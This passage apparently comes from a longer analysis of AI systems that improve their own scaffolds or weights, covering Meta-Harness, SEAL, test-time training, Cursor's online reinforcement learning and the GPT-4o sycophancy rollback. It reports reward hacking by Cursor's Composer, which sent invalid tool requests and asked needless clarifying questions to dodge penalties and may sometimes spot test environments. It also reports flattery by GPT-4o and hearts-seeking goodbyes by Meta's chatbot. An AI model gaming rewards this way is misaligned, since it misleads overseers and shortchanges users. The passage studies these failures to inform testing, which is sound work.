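In much of the work from 2026, the agent that edits the scaffold, which researchers often call a harness, is separate from the product it edits. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 searches for better scaffolds for other models. It can open the code, scores and full run records of every earlier attempt, and in the most demanding setting it typically read 82 files before proposing a change. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds and takes a few hours.

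Most of the gain came from letting the searching agent read the run records. On a set of text-classification tasks, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the agent could read them, 34.6% when it saw only code and scores, and 34.9% when it also had summaries. Unlike a score, a record can show which step caused a failure, such as an early decision to leave out a document the model needed later.

On the test set for these tasks, the best scaffold scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the self-updating playbook of *Agentic Context Engineering*, and used less than a quarter as much added context. It also averaged 73.1% on nine datasets not used in the search, against 70.2% for the playbook. In mathematics, a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems raised the average score of five models by 4.7 points, though the search had used only one of them. But a simple standard method of looking up problems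 achieved most of that gain.

Other methods differ in what they change and how they check it. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) adjusts all parts of the scaffold together so that the search can account for trade-offs between them. *AutoSaddler* (2026) diagnoses failures in run records and uses separate validation to choose fixes that should work beyond the failed task. It reports gains of 9.0 to 10.0 points over the original scaffolds on three agent benchmarks. *HarnessFlow* (2026) describes an earlier method, Self-Harness, that also validates changes made in response to failures. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine continues the DGM's line of work and guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

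These methods are hard to rank. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) points out that researchers give them different starting scaffolds, budgets and scoring rules, and it proposes a common test. It matters more for Drexler's separation that these methods, which automate the scaffold engineer's job, can finish before release and hand over a fixed program.

### How much comes from the scaffold

A gain from a better scaffold is easy to confuse with a gain from a better model, because new products usually combine the two. Lee and colleagues list results on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks for agents, including results for two scaffolds that were each run with the same two Anthropic models.

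| Model | Terminus 2 | Terminus-KIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.3% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 74.7% |

Replacing both the weaker model and the older scaffold adds 46.4 points. Changing the scaffold first adds 5.4 points, and then changing the model adds 41.0. If the model is changed first, it adds 34.6 points and the scaffold adds 11.8. The scaffold's share of the gain is therefore 12% or 25%, depending on the order. Neither figure is more correct, because the better scaffold helps the stronger model more than the weaker one.

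The choice of scaffold can still matter a lot. Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in the scaffold that Meta-Harness found. Another scaffold, ForgeCode, has a reported score of 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce it from the public code. Their own figure is probably somewhat inflated too, because the search and the final evaluation used the same 89 tasks. They defend this as standard practice for such a small benchmark, and they checked their scaffold's code for answers to specific tasks.

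In the DGM, changing the scaffold improved results far more than changing the model. Moving from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet added nothing with the starting scaffold and 9.5 points with the evolved one, while evolving the scaffold added 30 to 40 points with either model. But later models seem to need much less scaffolding. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 70.6% of SWE-bench in the 100-line mini-SWE-agent, about 20 points more than the best DGM agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it was tested on a larger set of tasks. In the Live-SWE-agent experiments, changing the model from GPT-5 mini to Gemini 3 Pro added 14.4 points without any tool-making, three to five times the gain from the tools. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models have allowed simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, but they expect harder tasks to still require external memory, parallel attempts and advanced tools.

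Comparisons between models on SWE-bench are also weaker evidence now. The benchmark's tasks come from public projects, and Zhang and colleagues thought in 2025 that the tasks were probably in the models' training data. A newer model has had more chances to see the solutions, so some of its lead may come from memorization. Comparisons between scaffolds that use the same model are more reliable, because both scaffolds benefit from whatever the model has memorized.

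Xia and colleagues also tested Live-SWE-agent on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of them and SWE-agent solved 43.6%. SWE-agent is a scaffold of nearly 7,000 lines with hand-built tools for viewing and editing files. The difference is only about 16 tasks, but it suggests that a strong model can make for itself, while it works, much of what developers used to build and test beforehand.

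## SEAL and test-time training: models that change their own weights

Voyager, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Live-SWE-agent all left the model's weights unchanged. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write the material for its own fine-tuning. Their method, SEAL, is meant to let the model retain what it learned from a text after that text has left the context.

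### How SEAL works

Suppose the new material is a passage about a museum that opened in 1932 after eight years of construction. A program gives the model the passage and prompts it to list implications. The model might write that construction began in 1924 and that the museum was open before the Second World War. Zweiger and colleagues call this output a self-edit. A training program then fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, and the updated model answers questions about the museum without seeing the passage.

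An outer loop of reinforcement learning improves the self-edits. In each round, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers trained and tested the model separately on each self-edit, three times each, and kept the self-edit with the best average score for each passage. They then fine-tuned the model to write self-edits more like those 50. They had first tried two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, but training was unstable.

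In SEAL, as in the networks that learned to play slot machines, a slow learning process in the laboratory produces a fast one used afterwards. SEAL differs in that its fast process also changes the weights.

The model's control over its own training is still narrow. In both SEAL and a follow-up study, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model can supply only training data and settings, and a fixed program updates the weights. The follow-up defines a self-edit more broadly than this, as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself, which could include rewriting its scaffold.

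### Remembering a passage

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on an open 7-billion-parameter model, using 974 questions about 200 passages that were not part of the outer loop. They trained the model either on one passage at a time, resetting it before each one, or once on all 200.

| Training material | One passage at a time | All 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
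| The passage and the model's implications, without the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. The model apparently has to be trained on a fact in several forms before it can use it, and the implications supply those forms. In the first test, SEAL's implications worked about as well as those from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. SEAL's lead of 0.7 points is too small to mean much with 974 questions.

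The outer loop accounts for only part of the improvement. When asked to rewrite the passage in a few different ways instead of listing implications, the model scored 49.4% without any reinforcement learning, better than SEAL's main result. Two rounds of the outer loop then raised this to 55.6%. Across five such prompts, the two rounds added between 2.5 and 11.4 points. Choosing a better prompt by hand therefore helped about as much as training the model to teach itself.

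SEAL is also an inefficient way to use a short text. Zweiger and colleagues chose these passages because the model could already understand them in its context. Changing the weights makes more sense for material that won't fit in the context or that the model will need repeatedly.

Reinforcement learning is slow here because every reward requires training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of 750 trials (50 × 5 × 3) took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. Once the outer loop has finished, the model can write a self-edit for a new passage and train on it in about a minute. A developer could run the outer loop once and then let each copy of the product keep learning with little compute.

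### Training on one puzzle at a time

SEAL's second experiment builds on an earlier method, test-time training, in which a program fine-tunes a model on the task the model is about to do. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

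The program has only a few examples, so it has to make more training data. If there are three pairs, it hides the answer to each pair in turn, shows the model the other two pairs and trains it to predict the missing answer. It also rotates, flips or recolours the grids to make more puzzles, up to 250 in all.

The program doesn't change the original weights. It trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and adds their effect to that of the originals. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

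*W* + *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* a short, wide one. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, *W* contains about 16.8 million weights. With the width of 128 that Akyürek and colleagues used, *B* and *A* together contain about 1 million. Deleting them restores the original model exactly.

On 400 public puzzles, test-time training raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1%. Part of this gain came from having the model solve rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle and vote on the answer. In a smaller experiment, the full method solved 29 puzzles, but it solved seven fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter instead of each having its own. Akyürek and colleagues also combined their method with another system, which brought the score on the public set close to the human average of about 60%, but the combination scored 47.5% on a hidden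 set.

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's ARC competition, described test-time training as a dominant approach and predicted that it would become the main way for language models to improve on tasks outside their training. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since Akyürek's comparison already lists 82.8% for OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model. Research on the method has continued, for example in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026), a controlled study of two ARC systems.

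People chose the training settings in Akyürek's experiments, whereas Zweiger and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter model choose them for each puzzle. Its self-edit specified which kinds of practice puzzle to make, how fast to learn, how many times to go through the data and which parts of the text to learn from. The outer loop used 11 puzzles. The model was then tested on eight new puzzles. It wrote five self-edits for each, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to a correct answer. The rate was 20% without the outer loop, and zero when the model only had the examples in its context.

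This test was small, and it favoured the model because the researchers chose only puzzles that it could solve with the best settings people had found. Those settings therefore scored 100%. The experiment shows that a model can learn to configure its own training, but a single configuration chosen by people still worked better.

### Temporary and lasting changes

Akyürek and colleagues write that methods of this kind "blur the line between training and inference", inference being the ordinary running of a finished model. But for a tester, much depends on what happens to the new weights after the task. Let *W*₀ be the weights at release and Δ the change that training makes. If the program discards each adapter, the weights for the first two tasks are

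*W*₁ = *W*₀ + Δ(task 1)

*W*₂ = *W*₀ + Δ(task 2)

If it keeps the changes, the second task starts from the result of the first:

*W*₂ = *W*₁ + Δ(task 2, starting from *W*₁)

A product that discards its adapters after each task stays fixed, even though it includes a training procedure. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes such a system for ARC puzzles. It returns to the same base model before every puzzle, then trains for 12 or 51 seconds, depending on the model, on one consumer graphics card. A developer can test the training procedure but not every adapter it will produce, as with Live-SWE-agent's tools. But because each adapter is discarded, a bad one can spoil only one answer.

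A product that keeps its weight changes has new weights after every task, but the developer tested only the original weights, *W*₀. The product's behaviour depends on everything it has trained on and in what order, so the same eight documents could produce 40,320 different sets of weights, one for each possible order.

There are good reasons to keep the changes anyway. On a set of 27 text-based reasoning tasks, Akyürek and colleagues raised average accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8% by training a separate adapter for each task, and a single adapter trained on all the tasks did better still. For example, training on logic problems with five objects also helped with problems that had three. A product that discarded each adapter would lose this benefit. The training could also reduce accuracy, which fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on a task that involved evaluating logical expressions.

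### How new learning damages old learning

Training a network on something new often makes it worse at what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model with two weights is enough to show the cause. It multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results. It starts with weights (0, 0) and has to learn two facts:

- For the input (1, 1), the answer is 2.
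- For the input (1, 0), the answer is 3.

The smallest change that teaches the model the first fact sets the weights to (1, 1), since 1 + 1 = 2. The model then outputs 1 for the second input, so training adds 2 to the first weight, giving (3, 1). This corrects the second answer but changes the first from 2 to 3 + 1 = 4, because both inputs use the first weight.

The model could have stored both facts. The weights (3, −1) give 2 for the first input and 3 for the second, and training on the two facts together would find them. Central development has an advantage here because a developer who keeps the old data can mix it with the new, which a product that learns from one document after another usually can't do.

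Zweiger and colleagues measured forgetting by giving the model eight passages in sequence. The model trained on a self-edit for each passage, then answered questions about all the passages so far. Accuracy on earlier passages declined as the edits accumulated, but it didn't collapse. SEAL's reward measured only how well the model learned the new passage, and the researchers suggest adding a penalty for getting worse at earlier ones. They didn't test whether the edits affected behaviour unrelated to the passages, such as refusing dangerous requests. A developer would need to know that before releasing a model that updates its own weights.

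A lasting change is also hard to undo. In the two-weight example, training on the first fact added (1, 1) to the weights, and training on the second added (2, 0). Suppose the first fact turns out to be false and the developer subtracts its change. The weights become (2, 0), and the answer to the second question falls from 3 to 2, because the second change relied on the first. To remove one fact without damaging what the model learned later, the developer has to return to a copy of the weights from before that fact was added and repeat all the later training.

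SEAL's outer loop needs questions with known answers, and most documents don't come with them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the document is still in its context. That would let SEAL learn from almost any text, but a model that misread the document could put the same mistake in both the training data and the answer key, and the test would then reward the mistake.

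### Architectures that learn as they read

SEAL and test-time training add a training program to an ordinary language model. Some newer designs build the updating into the network. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Hope, developed mainly at Google.

In an ordinary transformer, the attention layers respond to each new token, while the feed-forward layers, which store much of what the model learned in training, keep the same weights. Behrouz and colleagues treat these as two extremes of how often part of a model adapts. Their model, Hope, adds rates in between by replacing each feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. Suppose a chain has three blocks, which update every 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. While the model reads a 10,000-token report, the first block changes its weights 100 times, the second ten times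 and the third once. Each update uses the errors that have built up since the block's last update, such as errors in predicting the next word.

The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have learned. The slower blocks change less often, so they may still hold information that the fast blocks have lost. Behrouz and colleagues expect this to reduce forgetting.

Another part of Hope adjusts its own learning, using the text it is reading to calculate how strongly to learn from each token, how much of its existing memory to keep and what values to train towards. SEAL's puzzle solver set a learning rate once per puzzle, in a form that a person could read and reject. Hope may calculate thousands of settings per document as numbers inside the network, so nobody could review them one by one.

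Whether Hope's changes last depends on how a developer sets it up. In one version, a block returns to a starting state learned in training whenever its context ends, similar to test-time training that discards its adapter. If the slower blocks instead carry their weights over to the next document, the product itself has changed. A developer can also set the learning rate close to zero, which leaves the starting weights practically unchanged.

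Behrouz and colleagues want to eliminate the separate phases of training and use, and they recommend models that manage their knowledge continually. They compare current language models to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new long-term memories. Drexler used almost the same comparison to defend freezing a product. Their claims about what is possible are compatible, but they disagree about whether this limitation is a defect to cure or a useful precaution.

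*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) reports that Hope outperformed standard transformers on language modelling and common-sense reasoning. When Behrouz and colleagues had models learn new categories of text a few at a time, Hope also outperformed the other methods they tested, including in-context learning, on three datasets. These are the designers' own results for what Google calls a proof of concept. The *Nested Learning* paper describes existing language models as "largely static" after deployment, adapting only through in-context learning. In late 2025, then, Google's researchers still regarded models that update their weights during use as a research goal rather than an ordinary feature of products.

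### The dispute over learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel believes the main thing holding AI back is its inability to learn on the job. In an earlier essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he based this partly on more than a hundred hours of trying to build small tools for his own production work. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) makes the argument more generally. AI companies were paying for a supply chain of simulated workplaces to train models in skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel reasons that this effort would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills at work, and that if they couldn't, human-level AI wasn't close.

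Patel gives an example from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses the point, because the job depends on how one laboratory prepares its slides, and the next small task would need another training run. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for every part of their job.

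The first half of Patel's argument is weaker than the second. Even if models could learn Excel at work, it might be more efficient to teach it to them once than to have every copy learn it separately. Patel grants this for common tools like browsers, but he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to a company. If he is right, the case for local learning over Drexler's pooled learning is strong.

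Patel didn't expect continual learning to have a single solution. He expected it to improve gradually, as in-context learning did after GPT-3, with a first version from some lab in 2026 and human-level performance perhaps five to ten years later.

A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggested that agents with enough varied training might handle a new job by working things out in context and keeping notes, without lasting changes to their weights or a new architecture. Some of the evidence on stored skills supports this, such as the gains on spreadsheet tasks in *SkillAxe*. But agents can save false lessons when feedback is poor, and in early 2026 leading models still failed most of the *CL-bench* tasks. None of these experiments followed an agent through months in the same job, which is what Patel's claim is about.

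The same reader suggested considering a group of agents instead of one. The group could identify a skill it lacked, collect data, build a training environment and update the shared model. Suppose it needed 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a job. With 10,000 copies at work, each would need to gather only a tenth of what a person needs, so the group could still learn sooner. The reader acknowledged that this works only for jobs that many copies can practise at once, and gave winning a war as an example of one they can't.

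Patel likes a related suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents bring what they learn back to a central model. He expects diminishing returns, since the millionth consultant agent is unlikely to learn much that the others haven't.

Both proposals resemble Drexler's pooled learning, but in the reader's version the agents would also decide what to learn and run the training. Drexler relied on a developer to test each upgrade before sending it out, and a group that retrained itself would need someone outside it to do the same.

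## Cursor: a product retrained on its users' choices

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, already runs a form of pooled learning in which people stay in charge of the training. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, a model behind the editor's Tab feature predicts their next change. The editor shows the prediction if the model is confident enough, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) describes how the company trains this model on the suggestions its users accept and reject. The company uses online reinforcement learning, in which the rewards come from how live users respond to the current version of the model.

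By Cursor's count, Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and the company released new versions throughout the day. According to Jain, most other providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label data, and release a new model only every few months.

### Turning acceptances into rewards

Unwanted suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes no model could know what a programmer will do next. The reward therefore has to teach the model when to show nothing. Jain's example gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

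0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing a suggestion has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only if *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. Rewards of 0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one would move the threshold to 50%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, since it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

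An earlier product, GitHub Copilot, apparently used a separate filter to decide whether to show a suggestion. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that Copilot computed a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Drexler wanted developers to test components like this filter separately. Cursor instead put the decision in the model's weights, where it can draw on everything the model has learned about code but is harder to inspect.

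Cursor reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit to them was mostly fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 253, so rejections would fall from 750 to 537.

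### Why the training needs live users

Tab's training uses a policy gradient method, which lets the model vary its choices, observes the rewards, and makes the better-rewarded choices more likely. The rule for changing the weights is

∇*J* = E[*R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)]

Here *J* is the average reward, *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the model's choice, *R* is the reward for that choice, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model chooses *a* in state *s*. The symbol ∇ gives the direction to move the weights that increases a quantity fastest, and E is an average. The rule is correct only if the choices being averaged come from the version of the model now in training.

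An example shows what goes wrong with older data. Suppose users accept suggestion A 40% of the time and suggestion B 60% of the time. With Jain's rewards, A earns 0.15 on average and B earns 0.35. The previous version of the model offered A 90% of the time, while the current version offers each half the time.

| Source of 100 records | Total reward from A | Total reward from B | Training favours |
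|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 90 × 0.15 = 13.5 | 10 × 0.35 = 3.5 | A |
| Current version | 50 × 0.15 = 7.5 | 50 × 0.35 = 17.5 | B |

If the training program treats the old records as coming from the current version, it makes the worse suggestion more common. A developer can correct this by giving the old records of B more weight, but then ten choices have to represent fifty. Weighting also can't help with a suggestion the old version never made.

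Each training step therefore needs fresh records, and Cursor gets them by releasing each new version to users. In September 2025, rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles about 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

In the services model, feedback from use helps developers make the next release, but Cursor's training can't properly take its next step until people have used the model from the last one. The method also depends on the model varying its choices, so some of the suggestions programmers see are partly experiments.

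### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

By March 2026, Cursor had extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours.

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated workplaces. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is easy to simulate but the person directing the agent is not, so training on real use removes a source of error. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake and then tries tricks to get a better reward. This is another good reason to learn from real use, but it also casts doubt on tests before release, which also take place in artificial environments.

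Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' work with the current version. Cursor's programs convert users' responses into rewards and use these to adjust all of the model's weights. The company then runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench, and releases it if it finds no significant regressions.

Cursor also A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and the first two gains are small.

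Composer twice learned to earn a better reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer's request to use a tool was invalid. Suppose success on a task earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task 30% of the time. Trying the task then earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid request brings no penalty. Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures.

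In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This hack was harder to recognise because asking a question is often the right thing to do. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the reward. Tab's reward also gives a zero for doing nothing, which rightly teaches the model to keep quiet when it can't help, but when an agent has a job to finish, that zero can make avoiding the job the highest-scoring choice.

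Jackson and colleagues admit that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training, because the model can exploit any weakness in the chain from data collection to reward. But they think hacks are more likely to be caught, because real users complain where a simulation would just record a high score, so each hack serves as a bug report. Users can only complain about faults they notice, though. If a programmer misses a security flaw and keeps the code, the training will count that as a success.

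Simulated training has similar problems. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor and warned that this had made reward hacking more likely. In one kind of task, which Cursor calls feature deletion, an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's tests determine the reward.

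### What fits between two releases

In most respects, Cursor does what Drexler recommended: it trains centrally on pooled experience and keeps each version fixed until the next one replaces it. Quick releases strengthen Drexler's argument that pooling protects users from new faults. Suppose a fault affects one Tab request in 100,000, or 4,000 requests a day. Users would encounter it 280,000 times if the correction took ten weeks, but about 330 times if it arrived in the next version two hours later.

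But Cursor has little time to find such a fault before release. A test with 10,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of triggering it. More cases would help, and they can run in parallel, but other kinds of testing can't be sped up. GitHub, which trains dozens of candidate models a month for a similar product, first tests each one offline. Engineers at GitHub and Microsoft then use it in their daily work, and GitHub tries the most promising candidates on a small share of real requests. Engineers can't learn much about how well a model works day to day if a new version replaces it after two hours.

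Faults that take a long time to appear are the hardest to deal with. If someone finds a security flaw in code three weeks after Composer wrote it, the company may have released 100 newer versions of the model. Any of them may have learned from users who saw nothing wrong with similar code. As with SEAL, going back to older weights would undo whatever the model had learned since.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose each version is 0.1 points worse than the last at some skill, and the tests can't detect a difference of less than one point. If the company compared each version only with its predecessor, Composer could pass every test and still lose five points over 50 releases, which would take less than eleven days. Comparing new versions with a much older one would reveal the decline.

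Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Drexler's case for pooling assumed that agents share similar tasks, so where tasks differ, separate versions could suit their users better. But Cursor would have to test each version separately, with far fewer users to reveal its faults.

### When users supply the reward

Elsewhere in his 2019 report, Drexler warned against training an adviser to get its advice accepted. He wanted developers to judge advice by how well it works if the client follows it, so the adviser would gain nothing by manipulating the client. Suppose users accept suggestion A 60% of the time and suggestion B 30% of the time, but A saves them one minute when accepted and B saves them three. A reward for acceptance favours A, while Drexler's rule favours B.

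Cursor trains Tab by rewarding suggestions that programmers accept. This probably does little harm when the suggestion is a short piece of code, because the programmer can read it first and acceptance mostly shows that the model guessed what the programmer meant to write. The risk of harm grows when people can't easily judge what they are accepting, as with a long edit or personal advice.

Drexler nevertheless expected competition to reward whatever appeals to users. He also said developers should learn from users' responses, among other things, but he didn't explain how to collect those responses without training AI to appeal to users.

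### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

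The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. If OpenAI had been releasing versions at Composer's fastest pace, it could have put out nine more between Friday and Sunday, making the cause harder to find.

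OpenAI did not train GPT-4o online as Cursor trained Tab. It had released five major updates in about a year, or one about every ten weeks, so having only hours to test doesn't explain why its tests failed. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to measure sycophancy. The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether users liked the answers. Cursor's reported results for Tab have a similar weakness, since the company trained the model on acceptances and judged it by its acceptance rate.

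It's unclear from OpenAI's account how much the ratings contributed, because several things changed at once. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, isolated the effect of a similar reward at Meta. They trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would receive a Love reaction (a heart), and used its predictions as a reward alongside the usual ones for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on this reward, testing each on at least a million live prompts.

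| Weight on the Love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in several replies in a row. Before this training, only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart, so the 28% gain was about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Across ten earlier models, the predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with real reactions. But those models had not been trained on its scores, so the correlation couldn't show what would happen once a model was.

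*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar problems with a chatbot in production and concludes that models of user reactions are unsuitable as a direct reward in online training. For example, users often rated the final answer but not an early clarifying question, so the reward favoured long answers over questions. Composer's reward instead led it to ask too many questions. The chatbot's developers still used predicted reactions to help rank candidate replies, where other scores could outweigh them.

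After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle changes. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

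An automated test for sycophancy would fit into Cursor's five-hour cycle. Long-term satisfaction takes weeks to measure, and volunteers need time to form an opinion. A company that releases several versions a day could run these slower checks only occasionally, so most versions would reach users without them.

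## Coding agents that are both the product and the developer

People at Cursor run the training that improves the company's coding agent. At Anthropic and OpenAI, coding agents do a growing share of the work of building the next model. The public uses these agents too: Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people worked with its agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Drexler pictured a development process that supplied many narrow products, but in these cases one general model is both a product and a large part of the development process.

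Coding agents also do development on a far smaller scale. During a user's task, an agent can create another agent to handle part of it.

### Subagents made on request

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to replace an outdated payment library throughout a shop's website. The agent needs to know where the website's code uses the old library, so it asks its scaffold to start a second agent, which programmers call a subagent. The first agent writes the subagent's instructions ("List every file and line that uses the old library, and change nothing"), chooses its tools (searching and reading files) and limits it to 20 steps.

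The scaffold then starts a new run of the model with these instructions in an otherwise empty context. The subagent searches the code, returns a list of 14 places and stops. The scaffold copies the list into the first agent's context and discards the subagent's context. In terms of *f*(*C*, *M*, *S*, *W*), the agent has written a new *C* and narrowed the tools in *S*. *W* usually stays the same, although some scaffolds let an agent pick a cheaper model for a simple job.

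This subagent closely fits Drexler's definition of a service. It has a client, a bounded task and bounded resources, and it takes seconds to set up. The agent that made it performs what Drexler called the service of developing new services, and nobody had to build a self-modifying system to make that possible.

But the agent that needed the service also specified it and put it to work, without a separate developer or any prior testing. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that only the checkout pages use the old library and tells the subagent to search only there. The subagent follows this instruction and misses three places on the refund pages. The agent receives a list of 14 places and has no reason to look for more.

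The subagent's limits also differ in strength. "Change nothing" is only an instruction, which a model can misread or ignore. Withholding the editing tool is stronger, because the scaffold enforces it, but it fails if the subagent has another tool that can run any command, since commands can change files too. A scaffold can also prevent an agent from granting permissions it doesn't have:

subagent's permissions = permissions requested ∩ agent's own permissions

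The symbol ∩ means whatever is on both lists. If an agent may read and edit files and requests a subagent with permission to read files and send email, the subagent gets permission only to read files.

Limits on each agent don't necessarily limit the whole job. If each agent may create four subagents, three generations can produce 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 subagents. A spending limit of $1 per subagent would then allow $84 in total, so the scaffold has to set one budget for the whole group.

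### What the laboratories count

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much their agents contribute to the companies' own research and engineering. The table gives several of Anthropic's figures from *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Mythos Preview was one of the company's strongest models that spring.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Some lines matter far more than others |
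| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Measures quantity, so it almost certainly overstates productivity |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output with Mythos Preview | 4 times their output without AI (median of 130 people) | People tend to overestimate the benefit |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | A Claude model judged success |
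| Speeding up a small training program | About 52 times, up from 3 times a year earlier | Depends on how slow the program was to start with |

Merged code is code that has entered the company's shared codebase, so the first figure leaves out throwaway scripts. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more that includes scripts and experiments.

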